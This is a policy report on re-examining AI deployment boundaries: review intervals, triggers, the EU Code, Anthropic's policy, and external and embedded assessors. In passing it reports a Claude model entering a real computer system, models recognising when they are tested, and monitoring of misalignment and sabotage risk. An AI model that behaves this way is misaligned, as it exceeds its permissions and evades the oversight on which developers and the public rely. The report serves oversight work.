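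The broadest evidence on all four comes from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, whose participants included developers, deployers, evaluators and government staff. Because the report records what these people found difficult and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, it is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. The workshops are also now more than a year and a half old.

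#### Can anyone observe the changes?

Some changes are easy to observe. A bank can compare an agent's permissions with the approved list every hour, and software can raise an alarm if a model's version number changes.

A decline in quality is harder to see. Participants asked how to tell when a model had become "stale", and Rao and colleagues report that correct answers to compare with its output are often late, expensive or missing. The hospital can check a translation only by having someone who knows both languages read it. Suppose a clinician checks 100 letters a week and the rate of dangerous errors rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. There is still a 61 percent chance that the week's sample contains none, so the increase would probably go unnoticed that week.

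Other changes happen where nobody responsible can see them. Employees use AI services through personal accounts, and companies that build applications on a model may not tell its developer how their customers use it. More detailed records would help, but they could expose private information, such as what a patient told a therapy app. This premise therefore holds reasonably well for changes in settings and permissions, but much less well for changes in users and the quality of answers.

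#### Is assessment faster than change?

Dynamic assessment prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to assess + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the developer had a three-month deadline. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four incidents. If the simulated developer had needed that long to notice a failure, it would have missed its deadline.

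Workshop participants had trouble keeping up with vendors' releases and with new features in products they already used. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Human reviewers may also fall behind as the number of users grows. Automated tests are much faster, and participants discussed using language models to judge other models' answers, but someone still has to check those judgements.

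Assessment does not always have to be faster than change, because a deployer can delay some changes. It can keep the old model until it has tested the new one, as a bank does when it suspends an agent's profile after an update. But a deployer cannot delay changes it does not control, such as a new attack or a supplier replacing the model without notice.

#### Do the tests measure what matters?

Repeating a poor test only produces more poor evidence, and tests can mislead in many ways even before release. Participants in the NIST workshops named two more problems that arise when an organisation relies on the same measurements for a long time.

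One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people try to control it. For example, if a bank requires a minimum number of edits to an agent's recommendations, analysts can meet that minimum by moving a few commas.

The other is the streetlight effect, which means looking where data are easy to find. A company may track response times and complaints because it already records them. But people who receive a convincing wrong answer do not complain, and participants noted that users often ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single report would reveal them.

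The measure Clymer and colleagues chose, the time needed to defeat a safeguard, is better because it is closely related to the harm they want to prevent. But experts still have to estimate how much risk a given time implies. If they are too optimistic, the indicator can stay below its limit even when the risk is too high. They can choose cautious values instead, but Clymer and colleagues warn that this could cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

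#### Will anyone act?

One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring revealed an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also report weak incentives to publish incidents and pressure from competitors to move fast.

The misuse example is weak in its claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. The evidence for this claim is the developer's own policy, which shows what the company intends to do but not that managers would restrict a profitable product when the estimate passed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release, which would at least show that the company could carry it out.

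Someone with clear authority can act quickly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from Waymo's domain within days of the November incidents, and a hospital can stop using a translation tool the same afternoon it finds a problem. But the hospital can't repair the model and the developer can't see the translated letters, so a lasting solution requires both of them.

These premises are most likely to all hold in a narrow deployment with a measurable outcome and an owner who can switch the system off. The developer of a general assistant may be able to satisfy them for a few well-studied dangers, such as help with a particular weapon, but know little about whether the assistant's medical advice has become worse.

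### When the limit follows the system

Constant revision can turn a boundary into a record of whatever the system now does. Suppose a company adds to its domain every condition that the system has met without a recorded accident:

new O = old O ∪ {conditions met without recorded harm}.

O would soon contain almost everything the system did, because the boundary would move whenever the system crossed it. A method that calculates the ODD from operating data would produce this result if staff labelled every uneventful trip as inside it.

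Uneventful use is evidence of safety, but a small amount of it is weak evidence. After ten harmless uses in a new condition, a company can be 95 percent confident only that the harm rate is below about 26 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 harmless uses.

The objection is a good reason to control how a boundary is revised, but not to leave it unchanged when the evidence against it has grown. An organisation can keep the tolerable level of risk, T, fixed while it changes the conditions. If a developer could raise T every time its estimate passed T, no estimate would ever count as a failure. A suspicion can be enough to exclude a condition temporarily, but adding one should require tests with a pass mark set in advance. Waymo returned to freeways in July after working on the fault and was barred from them in November, which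 suggests that its evidence for widening the domain again had been too weak.

Weyns and Andersson include a similar safeguard in their design for systems that extend their own ODDs. A system that meets an unexpected condition first enters a safe state. It then looks for a new configuration that meets an "evolution target", a description of the additional conditions and the performance required in them. The system uses this target to judge when the extension is good enough. Weyns and Andersson describe parts of the design as speculative. The safeguard would offer little protection if the system could also choose an easy target.

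Old versions of the boundary are also worth keeping. Each of ten small extensions may look harmless next to the one before, and only a comparison with the original would show how far the boundary had moved.

### Harms that come too late to learn from

Dynamic assessment relies on experience, but some harms are too severe to let happen even once. As an example of a safety objective for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues give keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. If the true risk were 1,000 times higher than allowed, such an event would still occur only once in 10,000 years on average, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the developer had met its objective.

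Developers can measure warning signs instead, as in the misuse example, which helps when the harm develops slowly enough for them to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a new way around the safeguards let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Restricting access automatically when a warning sign appears would save time, but only for signs chosen in advance.

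For these harms, the boundary has to be cautious from the start. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin for improvements that users might make after release, including a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model. The model must be safe enough even with those improvements, and the developer must prepare a new case once improvements exceed the margin. This gives the developer time if it has forecast the improvements roughly correctly.

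Dynamic assessment offers less protection for a model that people can download. Participants in NIST's workshop described such open-weight models as harder to monitor and "impossible to retract". If new evidence shows that one is dangerous, the developer can revise the safety case and stop distributing the model, but cannot narrow the boundary for copies people already have.

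## How often a boundary should be re-examined

If a developer or deployer can still change a boundary, someone has to decide when to re-examine it. There are four basic timing rules.

| Rule | When a review is due | Example for the hospital's translation tool | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | After a set period | Every six months | A harmful change soon after a review |
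| Trigger | After a stated event or measurement | When the supplier updates the model | Events that nobody listed or noticed |
| Count of uses | After a set number of cases | After every 5,000 letters | A change between counts, or slow decay in a tool that people rarely use |
| Automatic expiry | Before the safety claim lapses | The claim ends after a year unless someone renews it | A harmful change before the expiry date |

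Reviews on a fixed schedule are easy to enforce, because anyone can compare two dates. They can also catch changes that nobody noticed when they happened. But they can be slow to do so. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a six-monthly review will find it after three months on average.

Triggers remove most of that wait, but only for changes listed as triggers. Incidents are poor triggers to rely on because they prompt a review only after something has gone wrong, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

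Scheduling reviews by number of uses ties them to the number of people exposed. If a review is due every 5,000 letters, a hospital that sends 100 a week would need one after just under a year, and one that sends 5,000 a week would need one every week. At ten letters a week, the first review would be almost ten years away, so the schedule also needs a maximum time between reviews.

If a scheduled review is late, the old claim stays in force. With automatic expiry, the claim lapses instead, as an Agent Reliability Profile does at the end of its validity window. This puts the burden of renewal on whoever wants to keep using the system, but a translation tool that still works may go out of use because an employee forgot to submit a form.

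### How far models move between reviews

Much of the argument for short intervals rests on how fast AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from METR, estimate that the "time horizon" of new models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. Over m months the horizon grows by a factor of

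2^(m/3.6).

| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon of the newest models |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, horizons would grow 2.9- to 3.6-fold in six months. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not test for the bias in the doubling time that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled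 people.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of task length. The best public models are now well past that range, reaching up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, though evidence on such long tasks is thinner.

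These figures compare successive models. A hospital that runs the same version from January to December does not get a tool that can do tasks ten times as long. Its boundary goes out of date for other reasons, such as a new children's ward or a newly published way around the safeguards. If the supplier switches the hospital to a new version in July, the model changes all at once, and a review in June would have missed the change.

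The time horizon also measures capability, not risk. A more capable model may translate doses more accurately but also be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger, and it gives the hospital no reason to test its letters ten times as often. The figures matter more to developers of the newest models, because a safety argument based on what a model cannot do weakens as its successors improve.

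Developers' tests also become too easy as models improve. At the growth rate METR reports, a time horizon of 27 hours would pass 40 hours in about two months. A developer whose longest test takes a skilled person 40 hours would need harder tests before its next quarterly review, and repeating the old ones more often would not help.

### The EU's schedule

The most detailed timetable for such developers is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act. The chapter provides for three levels of review.

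| Review | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Light tests, such as automated ones | At trigger points the company chooses, based for example on time, computing power, user access or affordances |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, whenever something materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for its most capable models |
| Review of the company's whole safety framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it is not following it |

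If the light tests, monitoring or incident reports reveal a problem, the company has to investigate more widely or deeply, up to a full assessment. It can reduce the work by reusing any parts of the previous assessment that still hold.

Before release, each company must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, a full assessment is due. The Code gives other examples of grounds for reassessment:

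- a material change in the model's abilities or affordances, for instance through further training or new tools
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that earlier tests were misleading.

The last of these is valuable because it covers cases where the model has not changed but the claim was wrong from the start.

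When the company itself changes the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change, so review does not lag behind the change. For everything else, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code sets stricter deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. But these deadlines also start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would not speed up the discovery of a breach that goes unnoticed for seven months, as the earliest of Anthropic's incidents did.

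The six-monthly assessment should catch what the triggers miss, but a company can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exception is the most doubtful. A fixed schedule is most useful when a company wrongly believes that nothing has changed, but that company would think it was exempt. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous as people find new ways to misuse it. This would give the company grounds for a full assessment, but only if it noticed the change.

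The six-monthly assessment rule covers only a company's most capable models, so older models are exempt from it. Yet customers may keep an old model for years because they have already tested it. The Code also applies to models and not to the systems built on them, so it sets no timetable for the hospital.

A longer interval between assessments needs a larger safety margin. The Code requires companies to leave room for capabilities to improve after an assessment, as well as for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards. A margin that is enough for three months may be too small for six, particularly if users are quickly finding better prompts and tools.

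The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter itself regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the pace METR reports, the time horizon of the newest models would grow about a hundredfold between reviews. Companies define their own trigger points and risk levels under the Code, which partly keeps it from becoming outdated, but they could choose lenient ones.

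### Anthropic's intervals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, set a three-month interval between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. A new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months.

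Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a three-month limit encouraged rushed ones. This explanation is plausible, although a company that relaxes a rule just after breaking it invites suspicion. Testers need time to find out what a model can do, because they have to try different prompts and tools and make repeated attempts. Anthropic admitted in the same disclosure that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind.

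Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and introduced Risk Reports. These quantify risk across all the models it has deployed, including the older ones that the EU's six-monthly rule leaves out. In May, version 3.3 refined the rules for "off-cycle" updates about the risks of individual models, so Anthropic now combines a regular cycle with triggered updates.

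Anthropic has also used capability, rather than a date, as a trigger for reassessment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did so because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It published the first such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Someone still has to judge whether a new model is "clearly" more capable.

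### What twelve companies had promised

Few companies have been as specific about timing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention it, to 100 percent.

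Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI came second with 33 percent, and Google DeepMind scored 20. A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's commitments.

Companies' scores for how often they test their models varied widely. Anthropic received 100 percent, as the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would require new tests. The South Korean company Naver received 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less.

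These scores depend more on how clear a commitment is than on how short the interval is. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from when its interval was six months, and it scored higher than Naver's, which had a three-month interval. They also scored only what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company may test more or less often than it says. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42.

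Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for improvements made after training, and G42 promised internal reports on its capability tests every six months. The EU Code and Anthropic's earlier policy also use six months, making it the most common interval among these rules. Companies may have chosen it more for convenience than because of evidence, since Stelling and colleagues found that no company had stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Without such a figure, a company cannot calculate how long it can safely wait between assessments.

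Google DeepMind's framework left updates to discretion rather than setting a fixed date or a firm trigger. Under the framework, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", with no commitment to regular stress tests of those safeguards. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its methods of bringing out a model's full ability, the highest of the 12, but its framework was weaker than Anthropic's on when to repeat the tests.

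Most frameworks would also miss changes outside the model. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on monitoring external risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled or powerful tools becoming cheaper. A company that retests only after an increase in computing power would not retest in response to either change.

Precise promises can increase a developer's legal risk. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises tests every three months and finishes three days late has clearly broken that promise, but it is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to test "as appropriate". A law that enforces whatever companies choose to promise therefore gives them a reason to promise less. Setting a minimum interval for everyone, as the EU Code does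 for its signatories, would reduce the advantage of making vague promises.

### Utah's first 500 patients

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that ties oversight of an AI system to the number of times it has been used. The system, from Nolla Health, examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and human clinicians take over severe or complex cases.

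Doctors check the work of Utah's prescribing AI in three stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering the next 500 or so patients, which would end it at around the 600th. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions, not patients. This could matter because a patient who needs three prescriptions would then count three times instead of once.

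Counting cases suits this pilot because each reviewed prescription adds evidence. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for errors that cause a few weeks of irritated skin. But 500 cases are too few to rule out rare harms, since a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of appearing among them.

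Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. Those tests could have revealed rarer errors if the cases resembled real use. But real patients may take poor photographs or forget to mention a medicine.

The decision to loosen oversight should depend on the error rate as well as the number of cases. Neither KSL nor Sunil mentions an error rate that Nolla must stay below to reach the next stage. Without such a limit, reaching the 500th patient would show only that many people had used the service.

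The rate at which patients join also affects when a review based on a patient count takes place. At one new patient a day, Nolla would reach the 500th only after the pilot was due to end. At 50 a day, it would get there in ten days, when the first patients would have had just one of their weekly check-ins. That is too early to know whether the treatment had worked, so a count also needs a minimum period long enough for harm to appear.

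The count also has to start again when the system changes. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the first 500 cases would be evidence about the old model, and doctors would again have to approve prescriptions in advance to learn as much about the new one.

Utah combines the count with other rules. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's exemption from normal licensing rules lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes. A change in the law can require an amendment, but the exemption stays in force until the parties sign one. This is more lenient than the rule for a bank's agent, whose profile lapses as soon as a listed change occurs. Keeping the exemption in force is reasonable when the change is a legal technicality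 about acne cream, but it would be a poor response to evidence that patients were being harmed.

### What reviews cost and what waiting costs

A shorter interval costs more in staff time, and a longer one leaves harmful changes in place for longer. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let c be the cost of a review and t the time between reviews, in years. Suppose that harmful changes occur λ times a year, that only a review reveals them, and that each costs h per year until then. A change waits half an interval on average, so the total cost per year is

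c/t + λht/2,

which is lowest when

t = √(2c/(λh)).

Suppose a full review of the hospital's translation tool costs £5,000, two harmful changes occur each year, and each would cost £80,000 a year if nobody found it.

| Interval | Reviews | Undetected changes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £60,000 | £6,700 | £66,700 |
| 3 months | £20,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 6 months | £10,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
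| 12 months | £5,000 | £80,000 | £85,000 |

Three months is the best interval here, but six is not much worse. Under the formula, the frequency of reviews should rise with the square root of the frequency of harmful changes. If harmful changes became four times as frequent, the hospital should review the tool twice as often.

Adding reviews triggered by known changes lowers the cost more than fine-tuning the schedule does. Suppose the hospital learns of three in every four harmful changes immediately, for example because the supplier has to announce updates. Only one hidden change then occurs every two years, and the best interval between scheduled reviews rises to six months. Scheduled reviews and undetected changes each cost £10,000 a year, and triggered reviews add £7,500. The total is £27,500, compared with £40,000 with scheduled reviews alone. The saving disappears if the announcements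 are unreliable.

Anthropic's worry about rushed tests matters here because the model assumes that every review finds every problem. A monthly review that catches only half the problems leaves each one undetected for a month and a half on average. A quarterly review that catches them all gives the same average delay with a third as many reviews. Before shortening an interval, an organisation should therefore check that its reviewers will still have time to review properly.

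Nobody knows λ in advance, but past reviews give some indication of it. The hospital could lengthen the interval after several reviews in a row find nothing, and should shorten it after two in a row find serious errors. A run of clean reviews might also mean that the tests are weak. The hospital could check this by adding a few letters with known mistranslations to the sample.

The formula does not work for catastrophic harm, because no organisation can sensibly put a value on such harm or correct it at the next review. A change that might give a model dangerous new abilities needs to be assessed before release, and the EU Code is right to require this for changes that companies make themselves. Scheduled reviews remain useful for threats that build up outside the company. At the current pace of progress, yearly reviews look too slow for developers of the newest models, and a six-month interval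 is defensible only with good triggers for earlier reviews and a generous safety margin.

For an ordinary deployment, it is sensible to start with events that trigger a review, add scheduled reviews to catch what those triggers miss, and make the claim expire if both fail. The hospital could keep its old model until the new version has passed assessment, have a clinician read a sample of letters every week, and carry out a full review every six months. An expiry date matters most once nobody is paying attention. If the employee who set up the translation tool leaves, the supplier's notices may go to an unread inbox and the six-monthly review may be forgotten, but software that blocks the tool after a year without renewal would still work.

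## Who should re-examine the boundary

Software can block a tool whose review is overdue, but someone has to do the review and decide whether the old boundary still holds. The candidates are the model's developer, the organisation that deploys it, an independent assessor and a regulator. An ideal reviewer would know the model, know how people use it and have nothing to gain from either decision, but none of the four meets all three conditions.

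| Party | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of its use | Interest in the answer | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most of anyone | Partial, from its own logs | Earns more from a wide boundary | The model, its safeguards and who has access |
| Deployer | Little | The most of anyone | Saves money with the tool but answers for its failures | Tasks, permissions and human checks |
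| Independent assessor | Whatever the developer shows it | Little, unless the deployer hires it | Needs both continued access and a reputation for candour | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Complaints and incident reports | Public safety, under political pressure | Permission to sell or operate |

Only the developer can search its own records on a large scale. After discovering a fourth incident in which a Claude model had entered a real computer system, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no further case as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

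But the developer is also judging its own work. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed the problem before the reviewers had read anything.

A deployer such as the hospital knows how it uses the model and can stop using it at once, but cannot repair it. Its incentives are mixed, because the tool saves it money on translators but could injure its patients. The Agent Reliability Profile for banks addresses such self-interest by reserving its highest assurance level for tests run by an independent assessor.

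An independent assessor has less at stake in the product, but it can examine only what its contract allows and can usually do no more than publish its findings. A regulator can impose a result, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The department's power to narrow the boundary proved more useful than its judgement in approving it, because the domain it had approved a year earlier had no entry for closed lanes.

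### What METR learned from a private report

METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an outsider can add a lot with fairly modest access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

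Because the verdict rests on what the July models could not do, it is weak evidence about any stronger ones that followed.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall verdict but overrated the monitoring.

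METR's access varied considerably during the autumn. The table compares the October review with METR's (2026) pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1 and with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests of its own during ten business days of access | Could edit METR's summary |
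| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| 5 November | Risk from automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information |

METR had already seen private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026): five passages that the public could not see, a draft internal review, and written answers to questions. Its access went much further in the November assessment. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two parties can evidently agree that a system is within its boundary but disagree about how close it is to that boundary.

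METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

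### Embedded assessors

Assessors who test only a finished model miss much of what a developer does with it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds that models may recognise when they are being tested. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also favoured periodically assessing a whole company over checking one model at its release.

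In autumn 2026, two developers let assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company gave the team's six members equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

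A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The next table compares Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic and those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

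| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | METR decides, with no company veto | Two reports by Apollo | Transluce has editorial control |
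| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public material |
| Notable limit | Anthropic's redactions can remove key evidence | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

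OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had told Apollo. These rights to disclose make it harder for a company to restrict an assessor quietly, but they don't produce the missing evidence.

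The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to come from models used internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad result, but customers and other researchers would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

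Of the other two assessors, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge whether it is safe enough.

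### When Anthropic's policy requires outside review

METR's reviews for Anthropic went beyond what the company had promised. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes a full external review compulsory only if a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
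- It has redactions so significant that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

Outside review is required only when a model crosses a high threshold and the report on it is heavily redacted. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, though METR and the company can disagree on this kind of question.

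Williams and Freund criticised these narrow conditions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* when Anthropic introduced them in February. They were writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views. They found that the company still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. Anthropic had argued that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that committing to work with such organisations would help create them. They still thought the risk reports valuable, particularly because the reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

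Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism. According to its log of changes, in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. If the trust is willing to request a review, having one no longer depends entirely on management.

A compulsory review gives reviewers fairly strong rights. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions and of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic's veto over METR's October review would be hard to reconcile with these terms, so a voluntary review can leave the assessor with fewer rights than a compulsory one.

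Anthropic can make a decision before it is reviewed, even when the review is compulsory. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy first approve the report. Anthropic then sends it to the board and the trust, and within another week to the reviewers, who are asked to comment within 30 days. The company hopes to complete future reviews before the board receives the report, but has not promised to. Reviewers cannot stop a release, though they can embarrass Anthropic into changing its plans.

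### State laws and guidance for banks

California, New York and Illinois have made some of these practices legal duties for large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Williams and Freund note that it also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

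Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An independent audit means the developer is no longer the only judge of its own compliance. But yearly audits are too infrequent to replace reviews after important changes.

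A law that holds a developer to its own framework is only as demanding as that framework, and most of the frameworks SaferAI scored were weak. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not break the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

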